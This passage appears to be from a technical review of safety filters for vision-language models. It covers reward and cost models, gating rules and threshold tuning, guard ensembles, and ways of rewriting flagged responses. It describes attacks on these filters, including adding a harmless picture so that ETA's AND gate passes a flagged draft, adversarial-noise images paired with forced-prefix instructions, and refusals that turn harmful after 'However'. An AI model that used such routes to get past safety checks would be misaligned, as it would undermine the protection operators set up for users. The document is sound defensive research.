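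Ji and colleagues use a reward model to score helpfulness and a cost model to score harm. Both models take the image and the question as input. For BeaverTails-V, the team recorded which of two responses was more helpful and, separately, which was safer. Each response is also labeled safe or unsafe.

The reward model uses the standard pairwise loss. The cost model's loss has a second part that uses the labels. If *a* is the more harmful response of a pair and *b* the safer one, it can be written as:

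loss = −log σ(*C*(*a*) − *C*(*b*)) − *k* × [log σ(*s*_a × *C*(*a*)) + log σ(*s*_b × *C*(*b*))]

Here *C* is the cost, *s* is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one, and *k* sets how much the labels count. The first part of the loss depends only on the difference between the two costs, as before, while the second depends on each cost by itself. For example, a safe response with a cost of −2 adds 0.13 to the loss before multiplying by *k*. If the model added 3 to every cost, this response would have a cost of 1 and add 1.31. Training therefore pushes the costs of safe responses below zero and those of unsafe responses above it, so zero becomes a natural threshold.

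With 30,000 preference pairs, the sign of the cost model's output matched the safety label 89.7% of the time, and the model ranked pairs by safety correctly 80.4% of the time. The lower ranking accuracy makes sense because a pair can contain two unsafe responses that differ only in degree. With 5,000 pairs, sign accuracy was 66.1% and ranking accuracy was 54.5%, while the reward model's accuracy was already 82.2%. Most of the gain in sign accuracy came by 10,000 pairs, when it reached 87.8%.

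An error rate of about 10% is too high to trust without checking, and the figure doesn't separate false positives from false negatives. The zero point also reflects the requests and labels in BeaverTails-V. The team graded safety from −3 to 3, with 0 and 1 for plain refusals and 2 and 3 for responses with stronger warnings and advice. A thorough answer to an ordinary question has no obvious place on this scale. An operator should test the zero threshold on harmless traffic before relying on it.

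The results also show that a safety score alone is a poor guide to helpfulness. When the team trained LLaVA-1.5-7B to maximise only safety, GPT-4o preferred its responses to the original model's in 95.7% of comparisons on safety but only 25.3% on helpfulness. The same could happen in a pipeline that selects responses by a safety score. Ji and colleagues use their two models to train a VLM to maximise reward while keeping cost at or below zero. A pipeline could apply the same rule to finished responses by choosing the one with the highest reward among those with a cost at or below zero. They also built a guard model that filters and regenerates responses over several rounds. Rho and Lee's reward model doesn't need a second model to set a zero point, because it learns from cases where people rejected every option, but its zero marks general acceptability rather than safety specifically.

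### Several scores from one model

*From Sparse Decisions to Dense Reasoning* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents UniRM, a reward model that gives each response five scores, for quality, privacy, bias, toxicity and legal risk. A single VLM processes the image, the question and the response, and five small output layers turn its final internal state into the scores, which range from 0 to 1.

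UniRM learns from individually labelled responses rather than pairs. People labelled 16,796 responses from 13 VLMs, each on one of the five dimensions. Training reduces the squared difference between the score and the label, so adding a constant to every score would increase the loss. A further penalty discourages the five output layers from relying on the same features.

In one example, the picture shows two children and the user asks which is more clever. UniRM gave the response "The left one" 0.95 for bias and 0.02 for quality. A refusal that explained why appearance is a bad basis for the judgment got 0.005 for bias and 0.80 for quality. ETA's instruction would favour "The left one" because it is a short phrase. UniRM also gave that response 0.64 for legal risk, which is hard to explain, so its scores shouldn't be treated as probabilities. Each of the five scores still needs its own threshold.

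Gu and colleagues compared UniRM with GuardRank, an earlier safety scorer built on the language model Llama 2, and with two general reward models. The model from *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025) takes images, while Skywork-Reward-V2 takes only text. The first two columns below come from the team's own test set, and the last comes from RewardBench 2, a text-only benchmark. All figures are percentages, and the second column averages the team's results for the four kinds of risk.

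| Reward model | Quality | Four risks, average | RewardBench 2, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardRank | 33.2 | 85.7 | 65.5 |
| Skywork-VL Reward 7B | 56.1 | 52.6 | 89.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 60.8 | 47.3 | 96.7 |
| UniRM | 99.3 | 86.0 | 91.9 |

UniRM's lead over GuardRank on the team's test set comes almost entirely from quality, and the two are about equal on the four risks. The Skywork models did badly on the risks, but the comparison puts them at a disadvantage because they were trained to give one overall preference score, not to label particular harms. Still, their results show that a model can rank safe text above unsafe text very reliably and yet be of little use for deciding whether a response is biased or breaches someone's privacy.

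### Tests of reward models that take images

In principle, a reward model that takes images doesn't need ETA's workaround, because its input includes any harmful text in the picture. But there is much less evidence that such models judge safety well. *Skywork-VL Reward* reports safety results on the original RewardBench, which has no images. Its image benchmark, VL-RewardBench, covers general instructions, hallucination and reasoning, according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), so it doesn't test safety.

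*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) did include safety. Each of its 5,211 test items has an image, a question, a good response and a bad one, and the judge has to pick the good one. The safety items cover bias and toxicity. In the bias items, the user asks something like whether the person in a photograph is rich or poor, and the good response is "unclear". In the toxicity items, the user asks whether a meme is mean, and the good response is the correct yes or no. A judge that guessed at random would be right about 50% of the time.

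| Judge | Bias | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94.5% | 58.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.8% | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 20.1% | 50.0% |

LLaVA-1.5-13B did far worse than guessing on bias, so it must have chosen the biased answer most of the time. One possible reason is that "rich" answers the question and "unclear" doesn't. If so, this is the same problem Ding and colleagues describe, where a refusal loses to a response that does what the user asked. Here, though, the judge had the image, so adding the image may not be enough if the judge still ranks helpfulness first.

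These judges are general VLMs from 2023 and 2024 that the team prompted to compare responses, not dedicated reward models. The items also don't include requests for dangerous instructions, which are the main concern for a filter like ETA's.

Newer judges tend to score higher on Multimodal RewardBench as a whole. The best score in the benchmark's original paper was 72.0%. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang and colleagues report 82.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 82.2% for R1-Reward, an open reward model with 7 billion parameters. However, GPT-5 scored only 64.6%, so a stronger model isn't always a better judge.

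The team also built an image benchmark with 240 prompts, 80 of them related to safety. For each prompt, the judge has to pick the response that people ranked best out of four, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-5 scored 87.1%, the team's own 4-billion-parameter reward model 62.5%, and Skywork-VL Reward 52.9%. GPT-5 also wrote some of the candidate responses, so a preference for its own writing could have raised its score if people often ranked those responses first. All of these scores combine safety with other tasks, so they don't show how often a judge would choose a harmful response.

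Yang and colleagues' reward model processes all the candidates together, which saves time but makes a fixed threshold even harder to justify. Its training loss compares the candidates with each other, so adding a constant to all their scores doesn't change the loss. Each candidate's score can also depend on the ones placed before it. The same response could therefore pass in one batch and fail in another. A model like this is better suited to ranking responses that a separate classifier has already passed.

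Published scores rarely isolate image safety, so an operator will need their own test, and *VideoRewardBench* (2025) provides a good method for building one. It collected responses from six models to each harmful prompt about a video, sorted them into safe and unsafe, and kept the prompts for which more than half, but not all, of the responses were unsafe. It then paired a safe response with the unsafe one closest to it in length, and three people checked each pair. Refusals are often short, so without matched lengths a reward model could do well just by preferring short responses. An operator can do the same with images, and should add long harmless answers to ordinary questions to find out how many the threshold would block.

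## Joining the two checks and setting thresholds

A pipeline with an image check and a reward check needs a rule for requests on which the two disagree. An AND gate intervenes only when both checks flag unsafe content, and an OR gate intervenes when either does. ETA uses an AND gate, with default thresholds of 0.16 for the image check and 0.06 for the reward check on the draft response.

Acting only when both checks flag a draft (an AND gate) interferes with fewer harmless requests than acting when either does (an OR gate), but it misses more unsafe drafts. The size of this tradeoff depends on how accurate the two checks are and how often they make the same mistake.

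### How the errors combine

Let f₁ and f₂ be the probabilities that the image check and the reward check flag a harmless request, and let m₁ and m₂ be the probabilities that they miss an unsafe draft. If the errors are independent, a mistake by one check makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely, and the joint error rates are:

| Gate | Flags a harmless request | Misses an unsafe draft |
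|---|---|---|
| AND | f₁f₂ | m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂ |
| OR | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | m₁m₂ |

Suppose each check flags 5% of harmless requests and misses 20% of unsafe drafts. The AND gate flags only 0.25% of harmless requests but misses 36% of unsafe drafts. The OR gate flags 9.75% and misses 4%.

Real checks often fail on the same cases. A question about a crime in the news, for example, might set off both. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both checks flag a harmless request is:

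P(both flag) = f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁) × f₂(1 − f₂))

This is the AND gate's false positive rate, and the OR gate's is f₁ + f₂ − P(both flag). Putting m in place of f gives the probability that both checks miss, which is the OR gate's miss rate. The AND gate's miss rate is m₁ + m₂ minus that probability. (Flags and misses can have different correlations.)

With ρ = 0.5 in the example above, the AND gate flags 2.6% of harmless requests instead of 0.25%, and the OR gate misses 12% of unsafe drafts instead of 4%. Correlation therefore reduces the main advantage of each gate, which is few false alarms for AND and few misses for OR.

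### ETA's results with each gate

Ding and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with each check alone and with both together. The unsafe rates come from the 265 requests in SPA-VL Harm, and the last two columns come from TextVQA's harmless questions.

| Rule | Unsafe responses | Unsafe rate | Mistaken flags | TextVQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 122 | 46.04% | – | 58.20% |
| Image check alone | 33 | 12.45% | 4.44% | 55.52% |
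| Reward check alone | 35 | 13.21% | 1.76% | 57.57% |
| OR | 31 | 11.70% | 5.98% | 55.11% |
| AND (ETA) | 45 | 16.98% | 0.34% | 58.15% |

The "Mis-Eval." column, which reports mistaken flags, seems to give the share of TextVQA questions that each rule flags. If so, the OR gate's figure should equal the sum of the two single checks' figures minus the AND gate's figure. This calculation gives 5.86%, close to the reported 5.98%. A different measure, such as the share of all flags that are wrong, would not necessarily add up this way. A flag counts as mistaken even if the rewritten answer is correct.

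If the two checks' errors were independent, the AND gate's error rate would have been 0.08%, but the actual rate is more than four times higher. The correlation between the errors is only about 0.10, but even a weak correlation makes joint errors much more likely when both errors are rare. The reward check flagged about 7.7% of the questions that the image check had flagged, compared with 1.76% of all questions. Requiring both checks to agree still removed about four fifths of the reward check's mistaken flags.

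The unsafe rates are less reliable than they look. If each request had the same draft and the same rewrite in every run, the AND and OR counts would add up to the same total as the two single-check counts. This is because a request that only one check flags gets its draft under AND and its rewrite under OR, and the two single-check runs also produce one of each. But the AND and OR counts add up to 76, and the single-check counts add up to 68. The difference probably comes from randomness in generation, since ETA samples its rewritten sentences.

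The OR gate's lead of two responses over the image check alone therefore means very little. Its lead of 14 over the AND gate is probably real, but the size of that lead is uncertain.

### What the rates mean for real traffic

Suppose an operator receives 99,000 harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones. Suppose also that the benchmark rates for TextVQA apply to the harmless requests and those for SPA-VL Harm apply to the harmful ones.

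| Rule | Unsafe responses | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 460 | 0 |
| AND | 170 | 337 |
| Reward check alone | 132 | 1,742 |
| Image check alone | 125 | 4,396 |
| OR | 117 | 5,920 |

The OR gate leaves about 53 fewer unsafe responses than the AND gate but flags about 5,600 more harmless requests, or 106 for every unsafe response it prevents. The reward check alone achieves most of this reduction with far fewer false flags. It leaves 38 fewer unsafe responses than the AND gate and flags about 1,400 more harmless requests, or 37 for every unsafe response it prevents.

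Whether 106 is too many depends on what a flag does to the user. If it only adds a short delay, an operator might accept it. On TextVQA, however, the OR gate lowered accuracy by 3.09 points, so at these rates about 3,100 harmless users would get a wrong answer instead of a right one. The AND gate's figure would be about 50. (Some of those answers may be wrong only in form, since TextVQA expects a word or two and a rewritten response is likely to be longer.)

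The share of harmful traffic matters just as much. If *h* is that share, the OR gate is worth its extra flags when:

cost of an unsafe response / cost of a needless flag > 1.07 × (1 − *h*) / *h*

If 1% of traffic is harmful, an unsafe response has to be 106 times as bad as a needless flag for an OR gate to be the better choice. The ratio falls to about 10 at 10% harmful traffic and rises to more than 1,000 at 0.1%. An OR gate therefore makes more sense for a service that attackers target heavily, or one where a single unsafe response could get someone killed. An AND gate is easier to justify for a general assistant whose users rarely ask for anything harmful.

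This estimate is weakest for harmless traffic. ETA's instruction to its reward model favours answers of a word or a phrase, which suits TextVQA's short answers unusually well. On long answers the reward check could flag many more harmless requests, which would raise the counts for the reward check, the OR gate and the AND gate.

### One miss is enough

With an AND gate, the original draft goes out if either check misses, so the gate misses at least as many unsafe drafts as the worse of its two checks. Zhu and colleagues reported that CLIP is inaccurate in complex scenes. That inaccuracy does more harm under ETA's gate, because when the CLIP check misses, the draft goes out even if the reward check flagged it.

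An attacker can exploit this by adding a harmless picture to a dangerous request. When a request has no picture, ETA uses only the reward check, which worked very well on AdvBench's text-only attacks. If the attacker sent one of those requests again with a photograph of a meadow, the image score would probably be below 0.16, so the AND gate would pass the draft even if the reward check flagged it as dangerous.

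This problem comes from the choice of checks as much as from the gate. Requiring agreement makes sense when both checks can detect the same harm, as with two guard models that each process the picture, the question and the response. An occasional mistake by one check can then be corrected by the other. ETA's image check has only the picture and its reward check has only the response, so one of them will often lack the information it needs.

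An OR gate closes this loophole, but it can't help when neither check has enough information, as with the spoiled food.

A rule between AND and OR might work better for ETA's two checks. The pipeline could intervene when both checks give moderately unsafe scores, or when either gives an extremely unsafe one. A plainly dangerous draft would then trigger intervention by itself, while a borderline image would do so only if the response also scored as moderately unsafe. This rule has four thresholds instead of two, so an operator needs more labelled data to set them.

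### Moving ETA's thresholds

Comparing the gates at one pair of thresholds is somewhat unfair, because each may work best at a different pair. Ding and colleagues tried nine pairs with the AND gate, combining image thresholds of 0.14, 0.16 and 0.18 with reward thresholds of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. A lower image threshold flags more pictures, and a higher reward threshold flags more drafts.

With thresholds of 0.14 and 0.08, the most cautious of the nine pairs, the AND gate had an unsafe rate of 7.92% and mistakenly flagged 5.20% of harmless requests. The OR gate at the default thresholds did worse on both, with 11.70% and 5.98%. In the traffic example, the cautious AND gate would leave 79 unsafe responses and flag about 5,150 harmless requests. For each additional unsafe response it prevented, it would flag about 53 more harmless requests than the default AND gate, half as many as the OR gate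 would.

Whether AND is the better gate remains unclear, because an OR gate with stricter thresholds might also improve on its default result, and the 7.92% is only 21 responses out of 265. The pipeline is sensitive to small threshold changes. In the sweep, two changes of 0.02 raised the rate of mistaken flags about fifteenfold, from 0.34% to 5.20%, so an operator who copies ETA's defaults for different traffic could get a very different balance.

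### Setting thresholds on held-out data

An operator should choose the gate and both thresholds together, using labelled examples that were not used to train or calibrate either check. The examples should resemble real traffic and include enough long, ordinary answers. Requests that share an image should all go in the same data split.

The operator runs the VLM once on every request and saves the draft and both scores. People then label each request and each draft as safe or unsafe. A script can use the saved scores and labels to try every gate and every pair of thresholds in seconds, without running any model again.

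The operator next decides how many needless interventions the service can tolerate, for example on 0.5% of harmless requests. The operator then picks the setting within this limit that misses the fewest unsafe drafts. Such a limit is easier to defend than a weighted average of the two error rates because the product team can understand what it means for users.

Saved scores don't show whether a rewritten response is safe, so the best few settings still need a full run. The operator should then test the best setting once on separate examples, because it came out ahead partly by luck and its results on the tuning data will be somewhat too good.

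Measuring a low error rate takes many examples. If a setting flags none of 1,000 harmless requests, its true flag rate could still be about 0.3%, close to ETA's 0.34%. Estimating a rate that low to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 13,000 harmless requests. Harmful examples are scarcer, and with 265 of them, the difference between ETA's two gates is still quite uncertain.

### Letting software search the settings

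Some settings, such as a safety instruction in the model's prompt, change what the model writes, so a script can't reuse saved drafts to test them. Each setting needs new responses, and trying them all becomes slow. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) tests a faster search on a text-only model, Mistral-7B-Instruct.

Four optional safety instructions and three modes for a harmfulness classifier gave 48 possible combinations of settings. Abdulkadir first tried all 48 on 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreak prompts and 50 harmless prompts. He then ran 24 trials with only 10 prompts from each set, using Optuna, a program that chooses each new combination based on earlier results. He retested the five best combinations on all 150 prompts.

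Optuna found settings about as good as the best from the full search, and Abdulkadir reports that it took about an eighth of the time. Its 24 trials needed 720 responses, compared with 7,200 for the full search, although the second test brings the total to 1,470.

The score that Optuna minimised is a good example of what to avoid:

score = 0.4 × malware success + 0.4 × jailbreak success + 0.1 × harmful labels on harmless prompts + 0.1 × latency

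All four terms are normalised. The third is the share of harmless prompts whose final response the classifier labels harmful, which Abdulkadir treats as a proxy for over-refusal. But when the classifier flags a response, the filter replaces it with a refusal, so blocking more harmless prompts can lower this share. With no safety instructions, the share fell from 42% without the filter to 22% with it. The score doesn't penalise needless refusals, so a filter that refused everything could score very well.

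The attack figures have a related problem, because the same classifier both filters and judges. In "mild" mode, the filter replaced every response with a harm score of at least 0.5, yet the classifier still counted 90% of the jailbreak attacks as successful. If it judged at the same threshold, it must have been labelling the replacement refusals as harmful, probably because of the prompts they answered. (The names of the modes are also misleading. "Strict" mode blocks at 0.8, so it blocks less than "mild".)

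The search method is still useful, but the operator has to give it a score that directly counts needless refusals, as judged by a different model or by people.

### More checks in an OR gate

An operator can also put more than two checks in a gate. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested combinations of defences for text-only models. They joined guard models with OR, so any one of them could reject a request or a response.

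The evaluation used 100 harmful goals and five attacks that worked well on undefended models. An attack succeeded on a goal if any attempt within a fixed budget got through. The table gives the average reduction in attack success on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, for guards that check the response. The last column gives the average change in a measure of how often a judge preferred the model's ordinary answers to a reference model's.

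| Guards joined by OR | Reduction in attack success | Change in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 67.0% | −4.1% |
| WildGuard | 70.8% | −6.8% |
| XGuard | 15.8% | −7.4% |
| Llama Guard, WildGuard | 83.7% | −7.4% |
| Llama Guard, XGuard | 70.5% | −8.0% |
| Llama Guard, WildGuard, GuardReasoner | 86.7% | −8.9% |
| All four | 87.6% | −9.1% |

If Llama Guard and WildGuard missed attacks independently, the pair should have reduced attack success by about 90%. The actual reduction was 83.7%, which suggests that they miss some of the same attacks. This calculation is rough because the figures are averages over several attacks and attempts. Their mistakes on ordinary requests also seem to overlap, which helps an OR gate. If those mistakes were independent, the pair would have lost about 10.6%, but it lost 7.4%.

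Adding a weak guard to an OR gate can bring little extra protection for the usefulness it removes. Adding XGuard to Llama Guard improved protection by only 3.5 points and nearly doubled the loss of usefulness. The fourth guard improved protection by less than one point over the other three. Before adding a check, an operator should test how many unsafe responses it catches that the existing checks miss, because its accuracy alone is a poor guide to that number.

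Luo and Han also combined two guards on the request with two on the response, which cut attack success by 94.6% and usefulness by 7.8%. They then tested this combination on two newer models, and it cut attack success by 92.3% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96.1% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

On the newer models, which combination of guards does better also depends on the harmless prompts used for testing. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the four guards rejected 8.0% and 7.2% of prompts on the two models, while a smaller combination of PromptGuard and WildGuard rejected only 1.2% on both. On ordinary instructions, the smaller combination did worse, reducing usefulness by 6.3% and 10.1%, compared with 1.9% and 2.5% for the four guards. An operator who used only one of these tests could pick the wrong combination.

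The study chose the best guards for each stage before combining them. Luo and Han point out that this method would miss pairs of defences that look mediocre separately but might work better together. The study also didn't use attacks designed to beat these particular guards. Text guards can't detect harm in a picture, so the percentages are a poor guide to how well image checks would combine in a VLM pipeline.

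### Learning when to intervene

The gates so far have two outcomes, so they treat every flagged request the same way. *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents JudiAct, a multimodal guard model that chooses among four outcomes. It can allow a response, warn (help within limits, with a warning), review (ask the user to clarify or verify something first) or refuse.

In one example, a user asks where the elevator is, and the picture shows flames and smoke. Directions to the elevator could be deadly, but a refusal would leave the user with no help. The right action is to warn the user and explain how to get out safely. If the user instead asks about a fire extinguisher with an illegible label, the response should go to review, because using the wrong type on a fire can be dangerous.

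JudiAct is a version of Qwen3-VL-4B trained on 20,126 labelled requests and responses. It first writes three short notes on what the picture and text establish, what condition the help depends on, and how the safety rules apply. It then uses these notes and the original input to give each action a probability, and the pipeline takes the most probable action.

On the team's own benchmark, its average F1 over the four actions was 75.3% for requests and 71.2% for responses, compared with 43.8% and 42.5% for the original Qwen3-VL-4B. Review was the hardest action, with an F1 of 46.3% for responses. People also find these distinctions difficult. Two annotators initially chose the same action 85.5% of the time. They most often disagreed over whether to allow or warn, and rarely over whether to allow or refuse.

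The team then paired several guards with an untrained Qwen3-VL-4B, which answered the requests, and placed each guard either before or after generation. Guards with two labels could only allow or refuse. The first column below averages five benchmarks of harmful requests, and the second averages four that also test whether the model helps when it should. Higher scores are better.

| Guard and position | Harmful requests | Help in context | All nine |
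|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 76.47 | 67.15 | 72.33 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B, before | 92.73 | 47.84 | 72.78 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B, after | 90.11 | 61.53 | 77.40 |
| JudiAct, before | 86.19 | 69.77 | 78.89 |
| JudiAct, after | 85.97 | 68.82 | 78.35 |

GuardReasoner-Omni stopped more harmful responses than JudiAct, but when it ran before generation, it also refused so much that the average was barely better than with no guard. Running it after generation recovered most of the lost helpfulness with little loss of safety, probably because it could then allow safe answers to suspicious requests. If a guard can only allow or refuse, whether it runs before or after generation can matter more than its exact threshold.

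JudiAct's advantage seems to come more from its extra actions than from better detection. With its output reduced to two labels, JudiAct averaged 74.6% F1 on three public benchmarks, slightly below two smaller guards, which scored 76.1% and 75.5%. It also didn't help on SIUO, which tests individually harmless pictures and questions that are risky together. There, 47.3% of responses were both safe and effective with no guard, compared with 43.7% when JudiAct was applied before generation and 46.7% when it was applied after.

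Choosing the most probable action ignores how bad each mistake would be. If JudiAct gives allow a probability of 55% and refuse 45%, the response goes out. But an operator who considers an unsafe response ten times as bad as a needless refusal should refuse, because the expected harm of allowing is about eight times that of refusing. This only works if the probabilities are accurate, so they need to be checked on held-out data, just as thresholds do.

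He et al. tested the two positions only separately. Luo and Han's best combinations used different guard models for requests and responses, which makes shared mistakes less likely. Running JudiAct in both positions would probably help less, because a model that misses a hazard in the picture before generation may well miss it again afterwards.

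## Rewriting a flagged response

When the gate flags a draft, the pipeline must replace it. A fixed refusal is the safest replacement and takes almost no compute, but it doesn't help the user. A second attempt at the same request may be safe or repeat the problem. The pipeline can also steer the VLM towards an answer that omits the dangerous part and still addresses the picture. The user who asked how to carry out a car attack might then get a refusal followed by an explanation of how barriers protect pedestrians.

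When a flag is a mistake, rewriting the response or reframing the request does less harm than refusing. Ding and colleagues designed ETA to rewrite flagged responses because they consider generic refusals unhelpful and unrelated to what the user asked.

### ETA's repair, sentence by sentence

ETA starts its new response with the prefix "As an AI assistant,", and the VLM writes five versions of the first sentence. ETA scores them and keeps the best, and the VLM then writes five versions of the next sentence, continuing from the kept text. This repeats until the response ends. ETA can't go back and change an earlier sentence if later ones turn out badly.

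The score of a candidate for sentence *i* is:

score = *w*_i × CLIP(image, sentence *i*) + *R*(all text up to and including sentence *i*)

where *w*_1 = 0, and *w*_i = 1/*i* from the second sentence on.

*R* is the ArmoRM reward, computed with the same safety instruction that ETA uses to check drafts. ArmoRM scores the whole response so far, so a sentence that turns a refusal into instructions can lower *R*. ArmoRM doesn't receive the picture, so ETA adds the CLIP score to favour sentences that fit it. The CLIP score covers only the new sentence, partly because CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens of text.

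The first sentence depends on the reward alone. After that, the weight on relevance falls from a half at sentence 2 to a fifth at sentence 5, because harmful content often appears after a safe opening. Suppose two candidates have these scores:

| Candidate | CLIP score | Reward | Total at sentence 2 | Total at sentence 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.250 | 0.160 |
| B | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.230 | 0.164 |

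A wins at sentence 2 because it fits the picture better. The two tie at sentence 4, and B wins at sentence 5 because it has the higher reward. Relevance can therefore outweigh safety early in the response.

In this example both rewards are above ETA's draft threshold of 0.06, but the search doesn't require that. At sentence 2, a candidate with a CLIP score of 0.30 and a reward of 0.05 would get a combined score of 0.20. It would beat a candidate with a CLIP score of 0.20 and a reward of 0.09, which would get 0.19. ETA would then keep text that its own draft check would flag.

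The relevance term can also favour the wrong sentences. If the picture shows a weapon, a sentence about the weapon probably matches it better than a sentence about where to get help.

An operator who replaces ArmoRM also has to adjust the weights, because ETA's formula works with rewards of roughly the same size as CLIP scores. A reward model that scored from −10 to 10 would make the CLIP term irrelevant.

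### Why the prefix needs the search

A safety prefix steers the start of a response, but its effect may not last. Ding and colleagues found that with only the prefix, LLaVA-1.5-7B often refused at first and then gave harmful content after a word such as "However". When a user asked for ways to exploit the driver's licence system, the model first declined to encourage illegal activity, then listed methods that included forgery and bribery. With the search added, it described the system's safeguards and the consequences of abusing it.

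The wording of the prefix also matters. Ding and colleagues tried three prefixes, all with the search, on a request for ways to defeat car alarms. "I'm sorry" led to a plain refusal. "As an AI assistant," led to a refusal followed by five ways to protect a car from thieves, the kind of answer ETA aims for. "I cannot" led to a refusal to give specific methods, followed by a description of thieves' general tactics, so the search doesn't always prevent the reversal. The team shows this comparison for only two requests, so an operator should test several prefixes on the VLM that will use them.

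### What each part contributes

The team also tested the parts of the repair separately with LLaVA-1.5-7B. The rates come from SPA-VL Harm, and the counts are calculated from those rates and the benchmark's 265 requests.

| Repair | Unsafe responses | Unsafe rate | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 122 | 46.04% | 7.64 |
| Search alone (reward and relevance) | 85 | 32.08% | 8.10 |
| Prefix alone | 82 | 30.94% | 8.25 |
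| Prefix and search (reward only) | 44 | 16.60% | 8.38 |
| Prefix and search (reward and relevance) | 45 | 16.98% | 8.50 |

The prefix and the search work better together than their separate results suggest. If each had removed the same share of unsafe responses in combination as it did alone, about 21.6% of responses would have remained unsafe, instead of 16.98%. A likely reason is that without the prefix, all five candidates may begin to comply, so even the best is harmful. With the prefix, more candidates are safe, and the search can avoid those that turn harmful after "However".

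These rates include unsafe drafts that the gate never flagged, so they don't measure the repair alone. The gate missed at most 44 unsafe drafts, since one version left only 44 unsafe responses in total. If every run flagged the same drafts and no rewrite made a safe draft unsafe, the prefix alone failed on 49% to 67% of the flagged unsafe drafts. For the full repair, the range is 1% to 37%, which is too wide to be very useful. Ding and colleagues could have settled this by reporting the unsafe rate for rewritten responses only.

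The CLIP relevance term raised the helpfulness score from 8.38 to 8.50 and added one unsafe response. Both changes are small enough to be chance. GPT-4-Turbo assigned the score on a scale of 1 to 10, and its prompt asked about harmlessness and detail as well as helpfulness, so part of the rise from 7.64 could reflect safer answers. An operator could reasonably start without the CLIP term and add it only if it helps on their own traffic.

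### Replacing the picture with a caption

ECSO, an earlier defence that Ding and colleagues use as a baseline, changes the input instead of editing the output. The VLM first checks whether its own draft is safe. If it classifies the draft as unsafe, it writes a caption for the image and answers the question again with the caption in place of the image.

This turns visual content into words. Liu, Shang and colleagues' test with captions suggests that the language model's safety training handles words better than images. But the second answer can use only what the caption mentions. If the caption for the photograph of spoiled food is "a plate of chicken and rice", the VLM no longer has any sign of the danger and may again explain how to serve it.

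A caption also doesn't help much when the attack is in the typed text. In one test, Ding and colleagues combined a picture containing adversarial noise (small changes to the pixels that push the model towards harmful answers) with an instruction to begin the answer with "Absolutely, here's". They also ran a version that kept ECSO's self-evaluation but repaired flagged responses with ETA's prefix and search.

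| Check | Repair | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InternVL-Chat-1.0-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 97.50% | 97.50% |
| Self-evaluation | Caption | 95.00% | 95.00% |
| Self-evaluation | Prefix and search | 25.00% | 32.50% |
| ETA's two checks | Prefix and search | 22.50% | 25.00% |

ECSO failed on this attack mostly because of its repair. Its self-evaluation must have flagged most of the unsafe drafts, because the same check with a different repair lowered the rate to 25.00% or 32.50%. ECSO's caption replaces the noisy picture but leaves the typed instruction in place. ETA's prefix probably works better because it sets the opening words of the response, which the attacker wanted to control. Every rate is a multiple of 2.5%, so the test may have had only 40 requests, but the gap between the two repairs is far too large to be chance.

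### Strengthening attention to the prefix

Zhu and colleagues found that in LLaVA, the attention on the safety prefix falls from layer to layer, and they blame this for refusals that later turn into harmful answers. Attention is the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones. For each pair of tokens, the model computes a raw score *z*, and a higher score means that the later token draws more on the earlier one. GuardAlign raises the scores between the words of the user's request and the prefix, in the model's middle layers:

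new *z* = *z* + γ × max(0, *q*·*k*) × *z*

Here *q* and *k* are the vectors that the model compares to get *z*, and γ sets the strength of the adjustment. The score goes up if *q*·*k* is positive and stays the same if it is negative, because the second term is then zero. The adjustment therefore strengthens links that are already fairly strong and leaves weak ones unchanged.

The formula also implies that GuardAlign's prefix comes before the request in the prompt, whereas ETA's comes at the start of the response. A token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the request's words can use the prefix only if it precedes them. As written, the formula doesn't adjust the attention of the response's tokens. It affects them only indirectly, through the model's altered representation of the request, which seems a weak basis for the team's claim that the safety signal persists throughout the response.

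Zhu and colleagues' ablation doesn't include an unadjusted prefix, so it can't show how much the adjustment adds. The adjusted prefix without masking left an unsafe rate of 32.12%, compared with 30.94% for ETA's prefix alone, although ETA adds its prefix only when both checks flag a draft. The set-ups may differ in other ways, but these results don't suggest that a strengthened prefix in the prompt works better than an ordinary one at the start of the response.

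### Guiding every token

ETA has to wait for a whole sentence before it can act. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *IMMUNE*, present a defence that uses a safety reward to adjust the choice of every token:

new P(token) = P(token) × e^(*Q*(token)/α) / *Z*

*Q* is the average reward the finished response would get if the VLM chose this token and then continued normally. A smaller α gives the reward more influence, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. At each step, Immune takes *k* candidate tokens from the VLM, calculates their new probabilities and samples one using those probabilities.

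Suppose the VLM is about to answer a harmful request. It gives "Sure" a probability of 80% and "I" (which would probably begin "I can't help") a probability of 20%. If *Q* is 0.1 for "Sure" and 0.9 for "I", an α of 0.5 raises the probability of "I" to 55% and an α of 0.2 raises it to 93%, so "Sure" remains possible in both cases.

Computing *Q* exactly would require averaging over every possible continuation, so a practical system has to estimate it. The quality of the estimate therefore matters as much as the quality of the reward model.

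Ghosal and colleagues report that Immune cut the success rate of text-based jailbreaks on LLaVA-1.6 by 57.82% compared with the undefended model and by 16.78% compared with the best earlier defence. They also report that it preserved the model's performance on MM-Vet, a test of general image understanding. In one example, a user asked how to break into a house and included a picture of a house with adversarial noise added to it. Two earlier defences produced harmful answers, while Immune produced a refusal.

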